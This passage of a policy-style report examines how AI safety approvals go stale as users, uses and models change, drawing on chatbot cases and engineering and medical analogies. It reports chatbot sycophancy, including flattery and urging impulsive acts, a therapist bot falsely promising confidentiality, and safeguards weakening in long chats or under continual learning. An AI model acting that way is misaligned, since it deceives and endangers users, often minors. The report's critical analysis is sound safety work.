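Megan Garcia brought that first lawsuit in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with one of the site's characters. Other families sued too, and the company settled several of the cases in 2026. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, and those cases never reached a trial where the company's internal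 tests might have become public, as Meta's did in New Mexico.

In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18, with tighter limits, especially on romantic content. It needed its own review because it was a new system, not just a new filter. The company has published no failure rates for it with either adults or teenagers, so outsiders can't tell whether it was safer or by how much.

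The announcement also implies that for the previous two years, 13-year-olds had been talking to the same model as adults. This is the part of Character.AI's record that looks most like an adult approval reused for minors. But a company can test the same chatbot separately for adults and teenagers, and no public evidence shows whether Character.AI did.

The new model also did not reach every minor. Users mostly reported their own age at the time, so a 14-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth would have got the adult model. A review of the adult model therefore still had to cover minors.

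### Ending open-ended chat, and the sale

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce better ways to establish users' ages. It could instead have kept open-ended chat for teenagers by publishing a test that showed its under-18 model was safe for them. Removing access is a legitimate response to missing evidence and is faster than a proper evaluation, but it works only as well as the age checks do.

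Less than a year later, on 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quoted the chief executive attributing the filing to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". That phrase is too general to show how much the lawsuits or the loss of teenage users contributed. The service stayed open, but the company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward.

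Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which Harrison Dupré links to the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for Character.AI's consumer platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both deals need the court's approval. The company announced the results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which lists the hearing for 7 and 8 December. It expects to complete the sales at the end of the month.

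Under the terms of the sale, no account of a user under 18 will pass to the buyer. State attorneys general say that minors hold 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts, Harrison Dupré reports. Some of those accounts may be inactive, so fewer than 2.1 million minors may still visit the site. But the count may also leave out minors who gave a false age. If, hypothetically, such minors held one in twenty of the other 19 million or so accounts, the buyer would acquire nearly a million accounts that belong to minors but are listed as adult. The buyer would need a real estimate of that share before it could treat its new customers as adults.

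The states' objections are mainly about privacy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, describes their filing and a test it cites by two consumer groups. In that test, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that everything the user shared "stays just between you and me". A reply like this can become more harmful after the test is over, because a false promise of secrecy matters more once the company holding the chats is for sale, though one transcript can't show how often chatbots said such things. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it is clear how the company built them.

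A chatbot's safeguards include the people who review reports, update filters and answer parents. A new owner may keep fewer of them, which could make the chatbot more dangerous even if the model stays the same. The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", but without a published review, outsiders can't check what those standards were.

### Overlooked minors and overruled warnings

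A stale approval depends on nobody reopening the question. In the running example, no one had told the managers that the adult results did not cover 13-year-olds. If the New Mexico filings are accurate, Meta's leaders did hear the concern and made a different choice. The content rules also suggest that at least one group of reviewers considered children and still approved the wrong standard. At Snap, by contrast, the problem was that nobody reread a written rating.

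A rule that makes a company repeat its safety review when minors gain access works well if the company overlooked the change. It helps less if the people in charge have already considered the risks, unless someone else can stop the release or must see the evidence. Still, a test might have influenced Meta more than its staff's objections did. By Meta's account, it kept a product off the market in 2025 because of measured failure rates, whereas the warnings in 2024 did not lead it to keep minors away from the characters. This evidence is limited, because it comes from only two episodes and Meta's account of the 2025 one is disputed.

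A decision to overrule a safety warning can also become a stale approval. Once leaders have decided that minors may use a product, the next team may treat the question as settled and add a voice or a longer memory without checking the assumptions behind the decision. There is no public evidence that this happened with Meta's characters, but the company's practice of turning past decisions into reusable requirements would make it easy.

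Character.AI is harder to classify. It may have tested its chatbots for teenagers and found them acceptable, relied on tests with adults, or done little testing of either kind. Only relying on tests with adults would count as reusing an adult approval. The company's years with a single model make that plausible, but settling the question would require its test records. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* lists the brand, website, apps and AI models among the assets going to the new owner, and does not mention safety records.

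## Changes in users and risks that no one signs off

Meta and Character.AI chose to let teenagers in, so each company had at least one chance to ask for a new review. Many approvals go stale without a decision like that, because minors sign up as adults, another firm builds the model into its own product, people bring different problems to the chatbot, or attackers find an easier method. The company learns of these changes only if someone is monitoring the right figures.

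### Minors in the adult version

Even if the firm in the running example had left its minimum age at 18, minors could still get in by entering a false date of birth. To find them, the firm would need age prediction, which estimates a user's age from behaviour.

OpenAI relies partly on age estimates to place users in ChatGPT's teen version. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals OpenAI uses: how long the account has existed, what times of day the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. When OpenAI is unsure, it applies the teen protections. It gave no error rate for the estimates.

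The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that the age-estimation system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives about 12 million minors in the adult version. This figure is very rough, because minors who give their real age go straight into the teen version regardless of the system's estimate, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). But the system may misclassify more than 12% of minors who lie about their age, because their stated age is one of its inputs.

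Errors in age prediction are hard to notice. Suppose a service has 1 million minors and 9 million adults (all the numbers in this example are invented). If its age prediction misses 10% of the minors, 100,000 of them end up in the adult version. If it also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, 450,000 adults end up in the teen version.

| | Adult version | Teen version |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100,000 | 900,000 |
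| Adults | 8,550,000 | 450,000 |
| Minors as a share of users | 1.2% | 66.7% |

In the earlier worked example, the chatbot failed in 0.175% of conversations with adults and, under the standard for minors, in 9.28% of those with teenagers. If everyone has the same number of conversations, minors mistaken for adults make up 1.2% of the adult version's users and experience 38% of its failures. But the firm grades their conversations by the adult standard. By that standard, their failure rate is only 0.355%, and the rate for the whole adult version rises from 0.175% to 0.177%, which is too small a change to notice on a chart.

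OpenAI can find adults mistaken for minors much more easily than minors mistaken for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have complained about being put in ChatGPT's teen version. They can leave it by proving their age with a selfie, and OpenAI learns of a mistake from each successful check. A 14-year-old in the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. A company that adjusts its system in response to the errors it hears about will therefore tend to make it more lenient and miss more minors. Nothing public shows that OpenAI has done this.

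The best sign that a minor has been mistaken for an adult is probably what the minor writes, such as a complaint about a teacher or a plain statement of age. Only the company can see these messages across millions of accounts, but it also has to act on them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's adult-registered test accounts stayed in the adult version after the testers said they were 13.

The harm from each miss also depends on how much the two versions differ. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic text chats. Its advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the mode in January 2026, partly because it expected minors to find ways in. The Decoder reports that OpenAI postponed the mode indefinitely in March. If the mode had launched, a 12% miss rate would have put the same number of minors in the adult version, but they would have had access to erotica. OpenAI would have needed to judge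 again whether 12% was tolerable, even if the age prediction had not changed.

### A general model inside a teddy bear

Age prediction needs an account with some history, which a small child talking to a toy doesn't have. In 2025 FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, was selling a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's technology. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tested it along with three other AI toys. Walker's *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills* reports that the bear sometimes talked about knives, matches and sex. PIRG's testers had raised a sexual topic themselves, but AFP quotes their surprise at how quickly Kumma escalated it and added new ones.

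OpenAI had reviewed the model. The usual checks it described in May 2025 covered general ability and chat, whether malicious users can get harmful help, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but none tested a toy. FoloToy chose the model, the bear and the customers, so it was best placed to test them together, but it is unclear what it tested before the sale. It later told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products and begun a company-wide safety audit. The parents who bought the bear had no review to consult and may reasonably have assumed that one existed.

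OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report (Michigan Public, 2025). Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes a statement from OpenAI that its policies forbid any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. OpenAI added that these rules apply to every developer who uses its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, and that it monitors and enforces them. The rules are a sensible minimum, but a toymaker could sincerely promise to obey them without ever having tested the toy with a child's questions.

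The product was a teddy bear, an unusually clear sign that its users would be children. FoloToy knew from the start what it was making. OpenAI could have found out by asking developers what they were building and for whom, or by checking the instructions FoloToy sent to the model, which presumably described a bear. In the public accounts, however, the warning came from PIRG, not from OpenAI's monitoring.

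Voice features make this kind of change more likely. Kumma has a microphone and a speaker, so a child who can't yet read or type can use it. A five-year-old can also use voice mode on a parent's phone, where the account is correctly registered to an adult. The company might detect a child's voice in the audio, with some loss of privacy. A parent in the room would notice sooner, but would not know what the safety reviewers had assumed about users.

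After OpenAI's suspension removed its model from Kumma, AFP found the bear still on sale at the same price, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The change of supplier alone meant that PIRG's findings no longer described the product parents could buy, which might have been safer or more dangerous. A test by an outside group can go out of date just as an internal one can.

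### Sycophancy and the growth of personal advice

The same adults can also start using the same chatbot for a new purpose. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began to reverse it the following Monday.

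OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review. The automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update based on the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor basis for the decision, because people tend to like being agreed with and a sycophantic model should therefore do well in a test of whether users like it.

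The update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. The two separate reviews in the earlier example of memory and teenage users missed the same kind of interaction.

OpenAI signed off the update, but nobody had signed off a shift in what people wanted from ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that people had come to use it for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Excessive praise for a poem is a nuisance, but sycophancy can do real damage when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage or stop taking medication. In the risk formula, both the share of advice conversations and the average severity of a sycophantic reply rise. ChatGPT had 500 million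 weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so every additional 1% who sought such advice meant five million people.

A change in use is only part of the explanation. OpenAI published no figures on how much the use of its models for personal advice had grown. Its own rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, which was reason enough to test for it. It's fairer to say the review had a gap from the start, which became dangerous when the use changed.

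OpenAI's analysts could have seen the shift in a monthly count of conversation topics, and only they had the data. The company's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but they did not decide whether to launch, and their work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

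### Longer conversations

People can change how they use a chatbot just by talking to it for longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly gives a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

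Longer conversations are riskier even if the safeguards hold up. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply has a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of the others. A test conversation with 20 replies then has a 2% chance of containing at least one failure, and a real one with 200 replies has an 18% chance. If the safeguards weaken after the twentieth reply, so that the chance per reply rises to 1%, the long conversation has an 84% chance. A test that stops at 20 replies has the same 2% chance of containing a failure in both cases, so it can't show whether the safeguards weaken later.

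*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI did not give the rates themselves. But if the rate of safe responses in the long conversations rose by half, it was at most two thirds before the update, because it can't be above 100% now. ChatGPT would then have failed at least a third of these conversations before the update. OpenAI had designed them to be hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

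The relevant signals are how long conversations typically last and the failure rate at each stage. The developer has both in its logs. ChatGPT already suggests a break during very long sessions, so OpenAI evidently measures their length. Outside researchers have to guess how long people talk, and a user who has been chatting all day is unlikely to know that the safeguards may have become weaker.

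### Memory and models that keep learning

A company approves a memory feature once, but the feature keeps storing more facts about each user. A tester with a new account sees how the chatbot responds to a user it has no facts about. After a year, it may respond differently to a regular user because it has hundreds of details about that person. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Stored context can also make replies safer. ChatGPT's improvement across several conversations came partly from short notes about earlier warning signs, which it keeps for a limited time.

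The simplest check is to send the same questions from a new account and an old one and compare the answers. OpenAI could do this with thousands of realistic account histories. Outsiders have to build up their test accounts over weeks, and the dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts shows how hard the results can be to interpret.

Memory adds text for the model to read, which someone can delete, but it doesn't change the model itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a bigger change, called continual learning, in which conversations with users alter the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers normally freeze a model after training, then evaluate and release it, so a test result stays true until the next update. With continual learning, the model people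 use after six months differs from the one evaluators tested, and no version number marks when it changed.

The essay's main example is an imaginary coding assistant that refuses dangerous requests when evaluators test it. After release, some users object that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. The assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies users, so it gradually refuses less, although no one attacked it or chose the change. A teenager who keeps pressing a companion chatbot could plausibly have the same effect, but the next teenager would meet a chatbot that had already learned to yield.

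According to the essay, continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models by January 2026 and was probably some way off. The GPT-4o episode was a slower form of the same process. The model learned from users' ratings to please them, and OpenAI tested a frozen version before release but missed the problem. Freezing a model gives reviewers a chance to catch a change like this if they test for it.

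For a model that keeps learning, the developer could store a copy of the approved version and regularly compare its answers with those of the current version. Only the developer could do this, and the model might learn from the test questions too. The essay suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each round of learning, but says the tools for this do not yet exist.

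### New evidence of harm

An approval can also go stale when people learn something about a model that was true all along. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of OpenAI's standards after the update. The August version had therefore given roughly three to five times as many poor responses as its replacement.

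For the update, OpenAI wrote new sets of test questions, including one on emotional reliance, and ran them on both versions, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By October, OpenAI had new questions to ask about the August version and a better idea of what a bad answer looked like, so E in the conditional claim had changed even though that version had not become worse.

Much of the pressure on OpenAI to review ChatGPT's safety again came from outside the company. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counts seven lawsuits against OpenAI in 2025 over psychological harm. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI first announced age prediction after a series of lawsuits and news stories about teenage suicides. Lawsuits contain allegations, and seven of them provide almost no evidence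 of how often a chatbot does harm. They also come late, because a family has to discover the conversations, find a lawyer and file a complaint. They are still a good reason to re-examine the kind of conversation involved.

Families, doctors and school counsellors are likely to see the harm first, one case at a time, while the developer can see how common the conversations are. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI released figures in October 2025 showing that millions of people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal plans. A psychiatrist with three worrying patients could not have worked out that figure, and OpenAI could not tell from its logs what had happened to the patients after they closed the app.

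### Cheaper misuse

A safety review may correctly conclude that a kind of attack is possible but too slow or expensive to be common. That conclusion no longer holds if the attack becomes fast and cheap enough. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would increase the number of attacks on systems with known, unrepaired weaknesses. In November 2026 it reported something similar, a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

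The NCSC said that the attackers were not exploiting any new kind of weakness, and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Reviewers who test whether a model enables people to do something new could therefore correctly find no effect, even while automation made an old attack far more common. The users of some of the software had also changed, since its makers had designed it for red teaming and attackers then adopted it.

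The official view changed within weeks. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software repairs. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months, but *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reported no matching increase in the exploitation of weaknesses. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. These statements do not all measure the same thing, but they suggest that public confirmation came about two months after the rise began. A company that signed an approval in early November, citing the best public information, could already have been wrong about the risk.

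The firm in the running example is affected even if nobody ever misuses its chatbot to attack anyone. It stores intimate conversations, and its approval may have been based on the assumption that few criminals would bother to steal them from a small company. That assumption becomes weaker as attacks become easier. If some of the conversations belong to teenagers who registered as adults, a theft would also do more harm than expected when the chatbot was approved.

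A national agency is well placed to see such a rise because it receives reports from many organisations, each of which knows only about its own incident. The model's developer may see part of it. The NCSC named two sources of cheap AI for attackers: capable open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. A commercial developer can look for accounts that behave like resellers, but the developer of an open model can't see what attackers do with it on their own computers. The firm can watch its server logs. The NCSC said the current attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later ones may be quieter.

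## How rocket engineering and medicine treat approvals when use changes

Long before companies released chatbots, rocket engineers and medical regulators dealt with approvals that no longer matched how something was used. A clear example is the failed first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket that reused guidance software from its predecessor.

### The guidance software of Ariane 5

Ariane 5 took off on 4 June 1996, veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. The European and French space agencies appointed an independent Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

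The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. One function aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had specified this more than ten years earlier so that they could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed this was because changing software that worked seemed unwise.

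The failure went through five steps:

1. As the rocket accelerated, the alignment function calculated a number that depended on horizontal speed.
2. The software tried to convert this number to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion failed about 37 seconds into the flight sequence.
3. The backup unit shut down. The active unit, which had identical software, shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.
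4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data.
5. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break up, which set off its self-destruct system.

The engineers had assumed, without saying so, that horizontal speed would stay low enough in the first 40 seconds for the number to fit. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast.

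The engineers had looked for conversions that could fail. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against flight-path data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements.

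In the conditional claim, S had stayed the same and C had changed. The old approval was still valid for Ariane 4. But the reasoning behind it had been weak from the start, because nobody had fully worked out what values the variable could take after lift-off, and Ariane 4's flight path just happened to keep them small.

Tests on the unit went beyond the environmental conditions expected on Ariane 5, but none used the new flight path, so more testing of the same kind would not have helped. In 1992 the project decided to replace the real units with software models in its full-system simulations, partly because it considered the units already qualified. The Board accepted the technical reasons but saw a "definite risk" in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

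The Board praised the project's documents for their completeness but found that their volume had hidden the crucial assumption from outside reviewers, so better record-keeping alone would not have been enough. It recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software, stating all restrictions on the equipment's use, and including the flight path in test requirements. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project to judge the substance of the arguments instead of checking that someone had done the verification.

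The backup unit did not help because it contained the same error. A chatbot firm that adds a second safety filter could have a similar problem if it builds both filters from adult conversations, since both may miss the same messages from teenagers. The firm's problem is harder to expose in one respect, because a chatbot may fail in only a small share of similar conversations, whereas the Ariane software would fail every time on the same flight path.

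### New patients for a cleared device

In medicine, the change is often in who the patient is. Many devices reach the US market through a submission called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees, it clears the device. The manufacturer must submit again before selling a changed version if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device or is a major change in its intended use.

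The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule. A device's indications for use describe the condition it treats and the patients it is for. Adding a new patient population likely requires a new submission. The manufacturer compares the two groups' demographics, diagnosis, prognosis, other illnesses and potential for complications, and a difference in any of these likely makes the population new. Demographics include age, so children would normally count as a new population for a device used in adults, even if the device stayed the same.

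The guidance covers changes to software labelling, though changes to the code are covered in a separate document. If the maker of a medical app for adults relabelled it "ages 13 and over", it could not treat the change as minor just because the code had not changed. One of the FDA's examples is a physical restraint whose label says not to use it on people weighing less than 100 pounds because of life-threatening events. Removing that restriction would likely require a new submission. The firm in the running example removed a similar restriction when it edited the age limit in its terms of service.

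If the FDA has cleared a device for three uses, the manufacturer can generally drop one without a new submission. The principle that narrowing use needs no new review is less reliable for a chatbot approved on an average failure rate. If a firm tests a chatbot on all ages together and then restricts it to teenagers, the adults' good results may have hidden a poor result for teenagers.

The rules on multiple changes address the problem of reviewing only what is new. Each time a manufacturer changes a device, it should compare the result with the version the FDA last cleared, not with the previous version, so several minor changes can add up to one that needs a submission. The manufacturer should also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gained a memory and then teenage users, a comparison with the original approved chatbot would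 have made someone responsible for reviewing the combination.

A manufacturer must make a new submission if its assessment shows that a change to a device could significantly affect safety, even if routine tests go well. This applies even to changes intended to make the device much safer, which is sensible given the mixed results of ChatGPT's teen mode.

The system still depends on the manufacturer's judgement, because the manufacturer first decides whether a change is significant. Meta's product teams have a similar role. But a device manufacturer must document its decision and show the records to FDA investigators on request. If the change needs clearance, the manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA has cleared it.

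Companion chatbots are largely outside this system. An FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair said the committee would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The committee was very worried about use by children. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that members discussed developing such devices for a specific age group, with possibly different approaches for children and adolescents. A chatbot sold for friendship may have the same conversations with teenagers as one of these devices, without any FDA review.

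### Adult drug data for children

Drug regulators can reuse evidence from adults when the patients are children, a method that the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common guidelines for testing medicines, calls paediatric extrapolation. It is the best argument against starting a safety review again after every change. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) took effect in the European Union in January 2025. The United States adopted it through the FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation*.

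Adult studies are reused partly for ethical reasons. A trial exposes children to risk, so they should take part only when researchers can't learn what they need without them. Repeating every adult study in children would also delay treatments they need.

A drug developer starts by comparing adults and children in three respects:

- **The disease:** its causes, symptoms and course.
- **The drug's pharmacology:** how the body absorbs, distributes and removes the drug, and how the drug acts on the body.
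- **The response to treatment:** how patients' condition changes at a given exposure to the drug.

Under the guideline, similarity is a matter of degree. The developer has to set out the evidence for each similarity, judge how strong it is, identify what remains unknown and plan studies to fill the gaps. If the evidence of similarity is strong, the developer may only need to find a dose that gives children the same level of the drug in their bodies as an effective dose gives adults. If a lot is uncertain, the developer may need to run a randomised controlled trial in children. Occasionally, the existing evidence is enough without a new study. The developer updates the comparison with whatever it learns and may then change the plan.

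Many causes of heart failure in adults differ from those in children, so adult results as a whole are a poor guide for treating children. But heart failure due to dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, is similar in both groups, so developers can extrapolate adult results to children with that condition. Reweighting test data relies on the same kind of similarity, but in medicine the developer has to give medical reasons for believing the groups are similar.

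Safety is harder to extrapolate than benefit, and regulators generally used to consider extrapolating it unacceptable. The guideline now allows this where the evidence supports it, but developers should also consider harms specific to the new age group. Corticosteroids, for example, can slow growth in children who have not reached puberty. A trial in fully grown adults could not detect this, no matter how many people took part. In such cases, the developer may have to monitor children for a long time after approval.

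The guideline also warns that overlapping confidence intervals are often not enough to show that two groups respond alike. A small study gives a wide interval, which overlaps with almost anything. Suppose the firm in the running example tests 30 conversations with teenagers and finds no failures. By the exact formula, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%. The range up to that limit includes both the 0.175% measured for adults in the earlier worked example and the 9.28% calculated for teenagers under the standard for minors. The firm would have found no difference between the groups only because its test was too small to detect one.

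The firm could still borrow the method. It might argue that helping a teenager with a crossword carries much the same risk as helping an adult with one, check a sample of those conversations, and devote most of its testing to conversations involving distress or role-play. This would be a reasonable use of the adult results because the firm would justify each assumed similarity and test the doubtful ones.

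The kind of study that saves drug developers the most work measures how much of a drug is in a child's blood and matches it to the adult level. A chatbot firm can't use this kind of study because a chatbot has no dose. The firm can count messages or hours, but an hour about football is not the same exposure as an hour about self-harm, and the user partly determines what the chatbot writes.

An AI firm also has less excuse than a drug maker for avoiding new tests. A drug trial in children requires children to take the drug, whereas an AI firm can run thousands of conversations with simulated teenagers without putting anyone at risk. These conversations have limits, but they can reveal many unsuitable replies before any teenager sees one.

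### Changes approved in advance

Makers of AI-based medical devices often want to keep improving their models after release, but submitting each improvement for review would take time. A US law enacted in December 2022 lets them request approval for certain future changes when they submit the device, by including a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

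An earlier version of the FDA's guidance gives more detail. A plan can include both automatic and manual updates. Test data should typically represent the intended users, including their ages. The FDA can set performance requirements and require the manufacturer to give notice if a device does not work as intended under the plan. A manufacturer that later seeks clearance for another device by comparing it with a device that has such a plan must use the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Permitted updates therefore can't gradually shift the baseline for comparison.

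A similar plan could suit a companion chatbot whose developer changes the model or its instructions every week. The developer could choose a set of test conversations and a pass mark in advance, and keep the old version in use whenever a new one fails. It would then have evidence about each version without holding a full review every week.

Frequent changes also create more chances for a testing error. Suppose the weekly test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time and the firm produces ten unsafe versions in a year. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe version reaches users is about 40%. A test that would be adequate for one release a year may therefore be too weak for fifty.

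The plan could also include lowering the age limit, but it would have to specify which tests with teenage conversations the chatbot must pass first. The firm would still have to run those tests, but it would avoid a second approval process. A plan covers only changes that the firm makes, so it would not apply to a shift in who uses the chatbot or what they use it for.

### Safety cases and written assumptions

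The Ariane 5 engineers had no easy way to find every conclusion that depended on horizontal speed. A safety case can make such conclusions easier to find if its writers state their assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a common form that consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Writers break a broad claim, such as "this chatbot is safe enough to release", into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

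If the firm in the running example had written a safety case and recorded the assumption behind each claim, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | After the age limit falls to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies are rare enough | Test conversations with adults | Users are adults | Recheck |
| Role-play replies are acceptable | Graded transcripts | The adult grading standard applies | Recheck |
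| Outsiders can't read stored chats | Security audit | The servers and access rights are unchanged | Still supported |
| A leak would cause limited harm | Interviews with adult customers | The chats belong to adults | Recheck |

The table shows that the firm does not have to repeat the security audit but must reconsider how much harm a leak would cause. Without the column of assumptions, the firm would have to repeat everything or guess which results still held.

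### Keeping a safety case up to date

Software can do some of this checking. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose attaching a list of inputs to each piece of evidence, with the version of each input. If the evidence used version v(i) of input i, and the current version is v'(i), the evidence is out of date when:

> v'(i) > v(i) for at least one input i

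The paper's example is a system that monitors fuel in heavy road vehicles. Suppose an engineer simplifies the software by moving one component's tasks into another, and updates the part of the safety case that describes those tasks. The engineer may not realise that a separate analysis, which showed that the software could not get stuck, was based on the old design. A program that compares version numbers would flag that analysis. With records of where each input came from, it could also trace the effect through several steps, such as from a reliability test to a list of possible failures, and then to a calculation that uses the list.

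The method is simple, and programmers already use version checks of this kind to rebuild software, but Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built it or studied whether it was practical for safety cases. A version number shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters, so a corrected spelling mistake could raise the same flag as a new age limit. The program can also check only the inputs on its list. The Ariane 5 partners had left the new flight path out of the requirements, so a list based on those requirements would have raised no alarm about it. The chatbot firm would need to list a description of its users as an input with its own version number, like the model and the filters.

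Even then, the description may stay the same while the users change. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses this kind of problem by linking a safety case to measurements from operation. Using the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, Denney and Pai derive safety indicators from the risk model in the safety case, measure them in use, and revise the estimated risk based on the results.

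The choice of indicator affects how soon a firm notices that its users have changed. Suppose the chatbot firm assumes that no more than 2% of conversations will be about distress, and sets an alarm at that level. In the earlier worked example, 1% of adults' conversations and 5% of teenagers' were about distress, so the overall share would reach 2% only when a quarter of all conversations came from teenagers. To notice minors sooner, the firm would have to estimate their numbers directly, despite the errors in age prediction.

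*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that software updates, new features and persistent warnings from a running system should reopen the specific claims they affect. Engineers would then rank these claims by how critical they are to safety and how much new evidence would cost, and decide whether each needs a proof, a simulation or human review. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds a plan for repeating tests, formal sign-off of the updated case, and release in stages when the full effect of a change is hard to predict.

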